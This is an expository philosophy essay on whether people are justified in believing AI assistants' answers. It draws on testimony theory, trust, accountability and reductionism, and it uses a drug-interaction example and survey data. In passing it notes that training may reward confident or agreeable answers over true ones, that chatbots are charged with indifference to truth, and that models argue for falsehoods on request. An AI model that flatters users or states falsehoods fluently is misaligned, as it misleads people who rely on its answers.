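# Trusting an AI assistant's word: when it is justified, and how epistemic autonomy survives reliance

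## What it means to believe an AI assistant's answer

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot or Claude, is a general-purpose AI system, built on a language model, that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask these systems about history, law, cooking, software and their own health, and often believe the answers without checking them elsewhere. Whether such belief is reasonable is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. Two debates in epistemology, both developed with human speakers in mind, bear on this question. One, which goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century, is about when one person may take another's word. The other is about epistemic autonomy, which means governing one's own beliefs, and how much of it a person keeps when she takes most of her beliefs from others.

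The running example is a woman who takes one medicine every day and has just bought a second for a cough. She asks an AI assistant whether she can take the two together. Within seconds it replies, in a few fluent sentences, that they do not interact at normal doses. She believes this and takes both, without reading the leaflet, calling a pharmacist or opening a web page.

### Four questions about one belief

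At least four questions apply to her belief: whether it is true, whether she is justified in holding it, whether she knows that the combination is safe, and whether she is still thinking for herself. The answer may be yes to some and no to others.

Whether her belief is true depends only on whether the medicines interact. If they do, it is false, however carefully she arrived at it. A belief is justified if it is reasonable or well founded, and a false belief can be justified. Suppose she has asked the assistant questions like this for two years, compared many of the answers with her pharmacist's, and never caught a mistake. If today's answer is wrong, she has been unlucky, but few people would call her unreasonable. Someone who decided by tossing a coin might be right but would have no justification.

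She can also lose her justification. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief by counting against either its truth or its source. The leaflet in the box may warn against the combination. Or she may learn that the assistant confused her cough medicine with another of a similar name. The combination may still be safe, but she has lost her reason for thinking so. A defeater can itself be defeated, for instance if the leaflet turns out to be ten years out of date.

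Much depends on the source's reliability, meaning the share of its answers to a given kind of question that are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that most people's friends speak very reliably about their own taste in music and less reliably about politics, so a single figure for what people say "in general" means little. Similarly, an assistant that is nearly always right about common painkillers may do much worse on a rare drug combination, or on a question that leaves out the patient's kidney disease.

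Philosophers disagree about whether an informant's reliability can justify a belief when the believer has no way to detect that reliability. The same entry describes a driver who hears from Rebecca that one highway is congested and from Umar that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but the driver has no reason to prefer either. If justification depends on an informant's actual reliability, the driver is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Critics find this hard to accept because the two seem exactly alike to the driver. A user with two equally fluent assistants on her phone may be in the same position.

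Knowledge takes more than a justified belief that happens to be true. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg illustrates this with two versions of a case, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wilma has long known Fred to be a highly reliable speaker. He tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day, and she believes him. In the first version, Fred knows this. In the second, he invents the story for reasons of his own, which he has never done before, and it happens to be true. Wilma seems to know only in the first version, though she has done nothing differently in the second. Similarly, the assistant could confuse two cough medicines and give an answer that happens to be true of both. The woman would then have a true belief from a source with a good record and still seem not to know. Goldberg concludes that the justification a hearer gets from a speaker depends partly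 on the speaker. If he is right, the woman cannot tell just by examining her own reasons whether she has that justification.

Thinking for oneself is also different from knowing. She could know that the combination is safe without working any of it out herself, or work it all out from pharmacology textbooks and get it wrong. Accounts of epistemic autonomy differ on whether it requires independence from others.

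Fred's remark to Wilma is testimony, which in philosophy means telling someone that something is so, as a source of belief for the hearer. A pharmacist's answer to a customer counts as testimony, but philosophers disagree about whether an AI assistant's answer does.

### How many people ask

Many people in the United States use AI chatbots, as the woman does. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American adults used them in late June 2026, compared with 49% in February. In August 2024, 33% had ever used one, though Pew worded that question a little differently. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which covers the February survey of 5,119 adults, reports that the most common use is searching for information, which 42% of all adults do, while 20% use chatbots to get medical advice. Among chatbot users, those shares are 86% and 42% (Pew Research Center, *American Trends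 Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Many people also get AI answers without opening a chatbot. Six in ten adults read the AI summaries above search results, and another tenth are not sure whether they do.

Drawing on the June survey, which covered health in more detail, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of adults use them to try to find out what is causing their symptoms, 22% to look for information about treatments (the item closest to a question about two medicines), and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The 34% shouldn't be read as growth from February's 20%, because the earlier question covered only "medical advice", and someone who wants a lab result explained may not think of that as advice.

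Of these health users, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% find it unhelpful. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, because a person who never checks can find a false answer helpful. Chatbots have not replaced doctors. In a late-February poll by the health research organisation KFF, reported by PBS, about 8 in 10 adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and about 3 in 10 from AI tools. Among non-users, 45% told Pew Research Center that distrust of the information's accuracy was a major reason they stay away from chatbots.

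### How an assistant produces an answer

Developers begin by training a language model on a very large body of text. The model assigns a probability to each word fragment that might come next, and training adjusts its billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually did. Writing about medicines contains many true statements about drug interactions, so a model that predicts it well will also produce many true statements. But the model learns to predict the text's mistakes too, and training doesn't give it a list of facts with their sources. Developers then train the model further to make it an assistant. People grade or compare its answers, automatic checks (often other models) grade many more, and developers adjust the model to produce highly graded answers more often. Graders can reward true answers only as far as they can recognise them, and human graders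 may also favour an answer because it is clear, confident or agreeable.

Current products also give assistants tools, so an assistant can search the web and draw on the pages it retrieves, query a database or run a program before it answers. What the woman reads may therefore come from training alone, from a page retrieved a moment earlier, or from a mixture. If the product shows links, she can check them. The wording may be much the same whatever the source, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one.

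### Hardwig on depending on other people

An obvious objection is that the woman has no evidence of her own, but philosophers addressed this objection long before AI assistants existed. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

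Hardwig proposes that a person B can have good reasons to believe something because B has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe it. He holds that B's belief can be rational even if B has not done the inquiry, could not do it, and cannot assess or even understand A's evidence. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture came to know more, which he regards as absurd.

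Hardwig also makes a more contentious claim, that B's reasons are not evidence for the thing believed. He argues that the case for the thing believed gets no stronger when B discovers that A has evidence, and that a chain of people who each appeal to the next must end with someone who has the evidence itself. If "evidence" means whatever makes a claim more probable, this looks wrong, since a competent pharmacist's "yes" surely makes it more probable that the combination is safe. But Hardwig expects disagreement over the word, and says that most of his argument needs only the point that B's reasons depend on A's, which is hard to deny.

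Experts depend on others in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, and none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows them, and he leaves the choice to the reader.

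Reading up on pharmacology might let the woman avoid relying on experts for one question, but Hardwig considers this a romantic ideal as a general policy. A person who tried to do it for every question would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than she could have had from others. Checking one expert's reliability also usually means asking another expert. Hardwig even holds that a patient whose doctors disagree should not read up on the problem and then make his own diagnosis. The quarter of American adults who ask chatbots about their symptoms are either doing what he warns against or deferring to a better-informed source, depending on what sort of source an assistant is.

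Hardwig's argument answers the objection that the woman's belief is second-hand, but it does not put the assistant in A's place. B's good reason is that A has conducted the inquiry that yields the evidence. A pharmacist has studied drug interactions, and her training draws on trials that other people ran. The assistant has run no trials, and at best its answer depends in the right way on the writings of people who have. The woman would need some reason to think that it does. Hardwig also allows a layperson to refuse deference when the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. The company that sells the assistant can have a stake in the outcome, but it is much less clear what bad faith would be in a language model.

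### Relying on a thing and trusting someone

People say they trust a pharmacist, a rope or a website, but many philosophers would use the word only for the pharmacist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers understand trust as reliance plus some further factor, and trust between people is the model for every other kind. Annette Baier, whose work in the 1980s set the terms of the debate, distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people respond to failure. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed, but she can feel betrayed if a friend breaks a promise to wake her.

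There is still no agreement on what the further factor is. Candidates include goodwill towards the person who trusts, a readiness to respond to being counted on, and a commitment to do what one is trusted to do. All of these are features of agents. If an assistant has none of them, the woman can rely on it but cannot trust it, and any trust involved is in the company that made it.

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, argues that this leaves out a second form of trust, which people can have in objects as well as in each other. To trust a source on some subject, in this sense, is to be disposed to accept what it delivers on that subject straight away, and also to deflect questions about whether to accept it. A beginning climber relies on the rope with her life but keeps testing it and worrying about it, while an experienced climber gives it no thought and attends to the climb.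 One training method has beginners jump off just above their last anchor point, over and over, until falling bores them. They already had good reasons to rely on the rope, and the training enables them to stop questioning it. Nguyen finds the same attitude in people who go wherever their phone's calendar sends them, or who let the order of Google's results direct their attention. *Hinge trust (2025)*, which draws on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, goes further and treats trust in people, objects and one's own senses as something that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs at all.

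Nguyen defends talk of trusting a rope against the objection that it is only a metaphor, since a rope cannot really betray anyone. He points out that people do speak of being betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, or by their own failing memory. On his explanation, they had built these things into their own thinking and acting, so the failure feels like the failure of a part of themselves. Even if the word is a metaphor, he adds, it picks out a relationship that goes beyond mere reliance. He means his account to supplement the others, which describe a different form of trust. For assistants, the choice of word matters less than the state he describes, which a person can be in whether or not the assistant has goodwill or any other feature of an agent.

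On this account, a person can also doubt a source in general but trust it in each particular case. Nguyen imagines a psychologist who studies the failings of human memory, including her own, but acts without hesitation on her memory of when her doctor's appointment is. A user might tell a pollster that chatbots make mistakes and then take both medicines without a second thought.

Unquestioning trust is useful because nobody has the time or attention to question everything, but that does not make it justified in a given case. Some people come to trust this way after long checking, while others have never questioned what they are given, like Nguyen's toddler, who eats whatever his father hands him. Unquestioning trust also makes people less responsive to defeaters, because it gives way only to considerations stronger than those that would ordinarily count against a belief. A woman who trusts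 her assistant in this way may see the warning on the leaflet and not ask whether it applies to her.

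## Whether an assistant's answer counts as testimony

A person can have what Nguyen calls unquestioning trust in a rope as well as in a pharmacist. Theories of testimony are narrower, because philosophers developed them for speakers. If the assistant's reply about the two medicines is testimony, those theories cover the woman's belief just as they would if a pharmacist had answered her. If it isn't, her belief may still be justified, but perhaps in the way that a belief about the temperature is justified by reading a thermometer.

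The main argument that it is not testimony has three premises:

- To testify is to assert something.
- Asserting something is an act for which others can hold the speaker to account.
- Nobody can hold an assistant to account for its outputs.

It follows that an assistant does not testify. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) defend this argument in *The Testimony Gap*. They apply it to machines in general and include ChatGPT among their examples.

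### Assertion and accountability

Testimony is, almost by definition, a kind of assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its primary speech act as saying, telling or asserting. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, mentions an awkward case, Sylvia Plath's diaries, which inform their readers although Plath did not write them for anyone to read. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes room for such cases by counting an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, or if someone reasonably takes it to do so. But she also holds that testimony comes from persons, with their various intentions, desires and motives, which seems to exclude an assistant's answer even when someone reasonably takes it to convey information.

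Sparrow and Flenady rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom to link assertion with accountability. On his account, someone who asserts that an object is made wholly of copper commits herself to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium. She also takes on a duty to defend the claim and act in line with it. Brandom describes a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child has the words right but can't really mean them. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) restricts assertion on different grounds, arguing that assertion requires an ability to transmit knowledge in a certain way, and that only something able to be a cooperative speaker has that ability.

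Most philosophers who write about the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot be morally responsible, though they disagree about why. Sparrow and Flenady's explanation comes from Wittgenstein. On this view, holding someone responsible makes sense only if she could feel remorse, and people tell remorse from irritation at the consequences by attending to faces and tones of voice. They could not do this with something that looks like a filing cabinet. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this explanation is controversial, and say that their argument needs only the conclusion that machines are not full moral agents.

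A capacity for remorse is a lot to require of anyone who says which platform a train leaves from. If asserting requires only that others can challenge a claim, ask for reasons and get it withdrawn, then exchanges with an assistant already look much like assertion. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get frustrated when they are evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. These habits don't show that the assistant asserts anything, since people can mistake a thing for a speaker, but they give some reason to doubt that accountability must include blame. Sparrow and Flenady reply in a footnote that ChatGPT can connect "red" with "coloured" and "not green", but cannot stop at a red light or answer for failing to stop. Assistants that run programs and search the web now act on some of what they output, so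 the reply depends mostly on the claim that an assistant cannot answer for its failures.

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a person's assertion differs from a machine's output because the person can be insincere. A person can assert what she does not believe without anything being wrong with her, but a machine whose output departs from its inner state has broken down. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) revive this argument in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*. The argument fits a speedometer better than a language model, which will argue for a falsehood on request while working as designed. Billy Wheeler makes the ability to deceive or withhold information the test of a testifier, and thinks some machines pass it. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, doubted that the chatbots of the time did. Arguing for a falsehood on request isn't enough to pass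 Wheeler's test, because an actor does that without deceiving anyone.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady conclude that if machines cannot assert, their outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for the machine. They call this the testimony gap, after the "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and no person seems fairly to blame. They think the two are often the same problem. In their view, an AI system that only listed targets, which people then attacked as a matter of routine, would be no less troubling than a weapon that chose its own targets.

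Sparrow and Flenady go too far in calling AI outputs "evidentially worthless," as one of their own examples shows. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot has no concept of red and has claimed nothing. Still, Brandom allows a listener to infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the two reliably go together, as they would with a photocell. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks, so the outputs are also evidence for anyone who knows about the correlation. Their argument shows only that the person who draws the inference is responsible for it, not the parrot or the AI.

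In the end they accept something close to this. A person who vouches for a machine need not be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that she has a record of sound judgement and has observed over time that the machine is reliable. If others challenge her, she has to give reasons for relying on it, because "the machine said so" is at best an excuse. The community can also withdraw its permission later, much as judges revise precedent.

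It is unclear who, if anyone, has vouched for the woman's assistant. Its maker offers it to the public, which suggests some confidence in it. But assistants commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes, which is nearly the opposite of vouching for them.

### The assurance view

The assurance view explains why a hearer might want more than a reliable correlation between what a speaker says and what is true. On this view, a speaker who tells someone something guarantees that it is true, and the guarantee itself is the hearer's reason to believe it. Moran develops this idea from earlier work by Angus Ross in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and argues that this reason differs in kind from ordinary evidence.

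If the woman sees her pharmacist swallow the same two medicines together, she has evidence that the combination is safe, whether or not the pharmacist wanted to be seen. If the pharmacist instead tells her that the combination is safe, the pharmacist openly takes responsibility for the truth of that statement. Moran holds that the pharmacist's words are a reason to believe because she takes this responsibility, and that a woman who accepts this reason believes the pharmacist as well as the statement. An assistant that cannot take responsibility for anything cannot offer this kind of reason, however often it is right.

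Álvarez and Espinosa raise the difficulty that people sometimes vouch for falsehoods. If a guarantee has no weight as evidence, it is hard to see why it should support a belief. One version of the view addresses this by holding that a guarantee gives the hearer a reason, but a good one only if the speaker is also reliable on the subject.

Álvarez and Espinosa draw on Paul Faulkner's trust theory, in which a hearer expects the speaker to be honest because the hearer is depending on her. Social norms support this expectation, since speakers caught lying lose other people's trust. Where such norms hold, the hearer's trust is evidence that what the speaker says is likely to be true. Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that testimony makes sense only within these human norms, and that generative AI stands outside them. The companies that sell assistants are still within them because they have reputations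 to lose, but a company's reputation depends on millions of answers and is hardly at risk from one about cough medicine.

### Text with nobody behind it

Reputation is also central to *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a forum post by a writer who goes by TsviBT. (LLM stands for large language model.) TsviBT argues that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as its words, so two identical texts can deserve different responses. Someone who makes a claim stakes some reputation on it, and others can question her and trace where she got it. If Carol and Bob each accuse Alice of something, but both are repeating what Eve told them, there is only one accuser. Similarly, two assistants that agree may have learned the same mistake from the same web page.

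The commenters disagreed in several ways. One said the experience of using a model contradicts the claim that no mental states lie behind its words, and expected the argument to end in a quibble like the one over whether planes really fly. Another pointed out that a model given a hard scientific task will write code and correct itself, which looks like investigation. A third thought no theory of language models was necessary, because someone who publishes a ghostwriter's expansion of a rough draft does nearly the same thing.

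One commenter compared two imaginary posts. The first contains a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and anyone can easily check it. The second contains Vietnam War veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a language model had written both posts, the number would be just as valuable, but the accounts would be worthless. The answer about the two medicines falls between these cases. It can be true without anyone having witnessed anything, but the woman has no quick way to check it herself.

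TsviBT mainly criticizes people who publish a model's text as though someone had written it, and accepts that such text would not be the publisher's testimony even if models turned out to have minds. Nobody has misled the woman about who wrote the answer she received. She can also ask the assistant follow-up questions, which a reader of a published text often can't do, although the replies come from the same system and may contain the same mistake.

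### Other ways to classify the answer

Freiman agrees that assistants lack the intentions, responsibility for what they say, and place in relations of trust that standard theories require of a testifier. He proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. First, the output must state a proposition or allow the user to infer one. Second, an AI system must have generated the output and an algorithm must have delivered it, with no other person directly involved. Third, receiving it must seem to the user much like receiving testimony from a person, which is a matter of degree. A Covid chatbot that looks up the latest vaccination figure and puts it into a sentence qualifies. A recorded station announcement does not, because a person composed it. A text message from Freiman's brother that Freiman's phone reads aloud does not qualify either, because it is still his brother's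 testimony.

Freiman then says that a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if these conditions hold and the proposition is true. Read literally, this is too weak, because the lucky answer from an assistant that confused two cough medicines would meet every condition without giving the woman knowledge. The definition works better as a description of a kind of source, which leaves open when that source can be believed.

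Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues that the category is also too narrow. He imagines a student who generates several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in. Her professor realises that a language model wrote it, but still learns something about Soviet media from it. A person was arguably involved, since the student chose the text. Web search creates a similar problem. If the assistant finds the manufacturer's leaflet and repeats a sentence from it, the woman may be receiving the manufacturer's testimony, as with the phone that reads out a message.

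Freiman had earlier proposed the category of technology-based belief, in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023). Such a belief comes from a nonhuman source, like a belief from an instrument, but its content arrives in sentences, like a belief from testimony. Freiman wanted to avoid attributing human agency to machines, which he thinks Christopher Green's view that machines can testify requires. He also rejects the suggestion that an assistant's answer is the collective testimony of everyone whose writing went into its training, because those people did not intend to testify to it. Iizuka objects that Freiman gives no conditions under which a technology-based belief is justified. This is a serious omission, since justification is much of the reason for sorting beliefs by their source.

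Ernest Sosa's account of instruments, as Iizuka explains it, requires that the instrument actually be reliable in the situation and that the user have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. The user may have seen it give good results repeatedly, or heard from others that it does. Sanford Goldberg also separates instruments from speakers, arguing that only a speaker can be fully assessed as rational and responsible. Freiman objects that such accounts suit fuel gauges and indicator lights but ignore the content of sentences. But a person can treat a sentence as an instrument reading, as Brandom's listener does with the parrot. A greater difficulty is that an assistant answers questions on almost anything, so its past answers are a weaker guide to its next one than the past readings of a thermometer, which measures only one quantity.

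Iizuka suggests classifying these beliefs by what the user does. Someone who looks at a clock showing 1:55:06 usually concludes that it is about 1:55, so a half-second error does no harm. She interprets the output instead of taking it at face value, and a user can do the same with an assistant. If the woman had concluded only that her two medicines have no widely known interaction, she would have been treating the assistant as an instrument. But she believed exactly what it said, so in Iizuka's terms she regarded it as a testifier, whether or not it is one.

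In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Fintan Mallory holds that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless and that users make believe that they mean something. This make-believe has a practical purpose, as it does in an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton. People who say that a town is on the arch of the Italian boot pretend that Italy is a boot in order to say where the town is. Mallory's view would explain how someone can talk to an assistant as if to a person without holding a false theory about it. It fits less well with a woman who is unaware of any pretence and really swallows the tablets. The pretence about Italy works only because the country's outline resembles a boot, and make-believe with a chatbot can likewise inform people only if its outputs match the facts well enough.

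Bell proposes modelling assistants as testifiers, without claiming that they are testifiers or changing the concept of testimony. He takes the method from Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. The first step is to find observable features that human speakers and AI systems share. The next is to check that these features produce the property of interest in humans, and that no known difference would stop them from producing it in AI systems. For example, a layperson choosing between two human experts can compare their track records and look for bias. Both bear on who is likely to be right, so Bell applies them to a choice between two AI systems as well. He sees the same method in Amber Ross's adaptation of Hardwig's conditions for deferring to experts. Ross would allow people to rely on an AI system that nobody can explain only if, among other things, no transparent system could do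 the task and the task is too urgent to wait for an explanation.

Bell concedes that the method gives at most indirect help with some questions, including what a language model must be like for its outputs to justify belief, which is a large part of what the woman needs to know. The method is also less neutral than it looks, because anyone who uses it to show that her belief is justified has already rejected the assurance view. On that view, a speaker's ability to take responsibility is what gives the hearer her reason, so the analogy fails for an assistant that lacks this ability.

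### Whether a source must know or care

Another argument against relying on an assistant is that it knows nothing and so has no knowledge to pass on. Many philosophers accept that if a hearer knows something solely because a human speaker told her, then the speaker knows it too. Baggio, in *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, calls this a counter-closure principle. Closure principles concern how knowledge extends from premises to what follows from them, whereas counter-closure principles go from a person's knowledge back to its source.

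The matching principle for inference has exceptions. A man looks at his watch, which shows 2:58, and concludes that he is not late for a meeting at seven. The time is really 2:57, so he has reasoned from a false premise, but he surely knows that he isn't late. Baggio's explanation is that the man could rely instead on a nearby truth, that it is about 2:58, which supports the same conclusion. Another man sees his classmate Nogot driving a Ford and concludes that someone in the class owns one. If the only owner is a different classmate, the man has no such truth to rely on, and he does not know that someone in the class owns a Ford.

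In Lackey's best-known case, Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, teaches the theory of evolution accurately without believing it. Lackey argues that her pupils, who believe what she teaches, come to know it even though Stella does not. Baggio, following Lackey, answers the objection that Stella is only passing on what her textbooks say, and that they are the real source, by replying that a creationist could have written the textbooks too.

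Baggio then adds an imaginary medical system, HealthBot-X, which has no beliefs. Tom has been ill for over five years, and his doctors cannot say why. The system suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. The doctors accept the diagnosis, and treatment helps. Baggio thinks this case has the same structure as Stella's. He argues that what matters in both is whether the source does its job competently within a system of reliable practices.

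Stella's case is convincing, but less of it applies to assistants than Baggio suggests. Tom's doctors had a test to confirm the diagnosis, so it is doubtful that they know it solely from the machine. Stella is also a person, and her school can hold her to account if she teaches the theory wrongly. Her case shows that a speaker can pass on what she doesn't know or believe, but it doesn't refute Sparrow and Flenady's claim that a speaker can't testify without being accountable.

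Defenders of counter-closure could also adopt a weaker principle, on which only the first person in the chain has to know. Biologists know that evolution occurred, and pharmacologists know about many drug interactions. Baggio's example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, counts against even this version, because AlphaFold produced structures that nobody had known. Biologists could still learn from it, since researchers had compared its predictions with structures they had determined by experiment. If this is right, the woman can learn from an assistant that knows nothing, as long as its answers depend in a suitable way on the facts.

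A related charge is that chatbots don't care about the truth. Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply the word to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), arguing that these systems produce convincing text without concern for its truth. They think the word fits even if a chatbot has no intention to deceive.

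The charge has led to a dispute about whether such systems could ever be epistemic authorities, meaning sources whose judgement people should defer to. Rico Hauswald, answering Moti Mizrahi in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective in January 2026, asks in his title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". The question is fair because Frankfurt's word describes an attitude, while reliability is a matter of how many answers are true. People who don't care about the truth tend to be unreliable because they seldom check what they say. But a thermometer can be accurate without caring about the temperature, because its makers took care to make it accurate. Developers may take similar care with an assistant, though graders who reward confident or agreeable answers undermine that effort. The charge is a good reason to test how often an assistant is right, but it is little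 help in predicting the results.

### Blame, guarantees and reliability

Whether the answer is testimony affects whom the woman may blame if it is wrong and she falls ill. She can blame a pharmacist for bad advice but, if Sparrow and Flenady are right, she cannot blame the assistant. Goldberg says that with a computer, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. Freiman describes this as a problem of "many hands", in which so many people contributed to a result that none of them is clearly at fault. Sparrow and Flenady add that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for outputs they never endorsed and could not have checked. Classifying the answer as testimony or not can't settle all of this, since a court can make the manufacturer of a faulty thermometer pay without deciding whether the thermometer's readings are testimony.

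It also affects what kind of reason she has. If a guarantee is a special kind of reason, she gave something up by asking the assistant instead of the pharmacist, even if the assistant is right more often. If testimony supports belief only as evidence, she gave up nothing of that sort, and the better source is the one more likely to be right.

A hearer needs a reliable source whether or not the answer counts as testimony. A pharmacist who sincerely guarantees her answers but is usually wrong gives her customers poor reason to believe them. Sosa requires instruments to be reliable, and Lackey requires the same of speakers' statements, though she does not require speakers to know what they say. Sparrow and Flenady usually expect whoever vouches for a machine to have some way of telling whether its outputs match the facts. Philosophers disagree about whether the hearer also needs evidence that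 the source is reliable or may believe it by default. A theory of what speakers must be like does not settle this, as *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* points out about its own argument.

A user can make up for some unreliability by rejecting bad answers, and Iizuka offers a simple model of how much. Let *a* be the probability that an answer is true. Let *b* be the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, which means believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an answer she believes is true is

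*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the assistant is right 60% of the time and the user judges correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers she believes are true. Iizuka warns that nobody knew how well people's ability to spot false statements would work on AI systems, which may not give the signs that human speakers do. The woman knows no pharmacology, and a false answer would have read as smoothly as a true one, so her *b* may be close to 0.5. At 0.5 the formula reduces to *a*, so 60% of the answers she believes are true. If she tends to find false answers more convincing than true ones, so that *b* falls to 0.4, only half of the answers she believes are true.

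## Whether trusting a speaker needs independent reasons

Reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if he has reasons that do not rest on that speaker's word. Non-reductionists hold that he may believe the speaker by default, unless he has a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt the speaker or the claim. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, introduces the dispute with a conversation between strangers. One says that she grew up in Spokane, and the other has no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. A non-reductionist would say that he may believe her, while a reductionist would say that he should suspend judgement until he has some reason to think she is sincere and competent.

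Someone who opens an AI assistant for the first time and asks whether two medicines interact is in much the same position, except that no person is speaking to her. Philosophers developed their arguments for human speakers, and some depend on facts about humans that may not be true of assistants.

### Hume's appeal to experience

David Hume argued in 1748 that our confidence in testimony rests on "no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony", which includes seeing how often the facts match what witnesses report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out the inference that a follower of Hume would attribute to a hearer: this person is telling me something; people like her have generally been right about such things; so she is probably right now. If this inference is all that justifies the hearer's belief, testimony is not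 a separate source of justification. The belief is justified by perceiving the words, remembering how earlier reports turned out, and reasoning from both.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern reductionists agree that a hearer must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and that she must have no undefeated defeater. This excludes the speaker's own word, and also a third person's word unless the hearer has reasons to trust that person that don't ultimately rest on testimony. Suppose the woman with the two medicines has spent two years comparing the assistant's answers with her pharmacist's. The comparisons count in the assistant's favour only if her confidence in the pharmacist ultimately rests on something other than what people have told her about pharmacists.

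Philosophers usually read Hume as a global reductionist, who thinks a hearer needs evidence that testimony in general is reliable. In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady argued that nobody could collect this evidence without relying on testimony. A hearer who checks Alice's word by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, must then either return to Alice or find someone else to vouch for Carly. Nobody has time to do all the checking himself, because it would mean confirming a great many claims about history, biology and medicine. Coady traced the problem to Hume's phrase "our observation", which could mean each person's observations or humanity's. One person's observations are far too few to support a conclusion about testimony in general, and each person knows about most of humanity's observations only from others.

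### Fricker on monitoring the speaker

Elizabeth Fricker avoids the circle with a local version of reductionism, on which a hearer needs no view about testimony in general, only reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this subject and this occasion. For example, if a friend of many years says he has a new puppy, the hearer may have visited after similar announcements and seen the animal, so she doesn't need a third person to vouch for him. Fricker also requires the hearer to keep monitoring the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, and argues in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a hearer who neglects this is gullible.

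Young children are the standard counterexample. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to confirm many of her parents' reports, so she can't have the reasons Fricker requires. Yet it seems absurd to say that she is never justified in believing her parents. In reply, Fricker exempts children while they are still developing but keeps the requirement for adults. This answers the counterexample but leaves a difficulty about adults, because much of what they know about people, and so much of what they use to judge a speaker, they learned in childhood from people they had not assessed.

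Adults often lack evidence too. A traveller in a new country asks a passer-by where her hotel is, and he says it is three blocks down the road. She knows nothing about him and little about how honestly people there answer such questions, but most people would say she is justified in believing him. Tim Kenyon replies that a hearer can draw on the setting even when the speaker is a stranger. Other reductionists appeal to inference to the best explanation. The traveller might reason that the most likely explanation for the man's answer is that he knows where the hotel is and has no motive to mislead her.

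These replies are plausible for passers-by because adults know a great deal about why people say things. They are weaker for an assistant. The best explanation of its reply about the two medicines may be that they do not interact, or it may be that such sentences are common in writing about cough medicine. A first-time user has little basis for choosing between them.

Monitoring may also achieve less than Fricker hopes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber argue from social psychology that people are poor at detecting false testimony, though Dan Sperber and others cite evidence to the contrary. If Michaelian and Shieber are right, a hearer who watches a speaker closely and notices nothing wrong has learned little. She has even less to watch in fluent text, which has no tone of voice and may show no hesitation.

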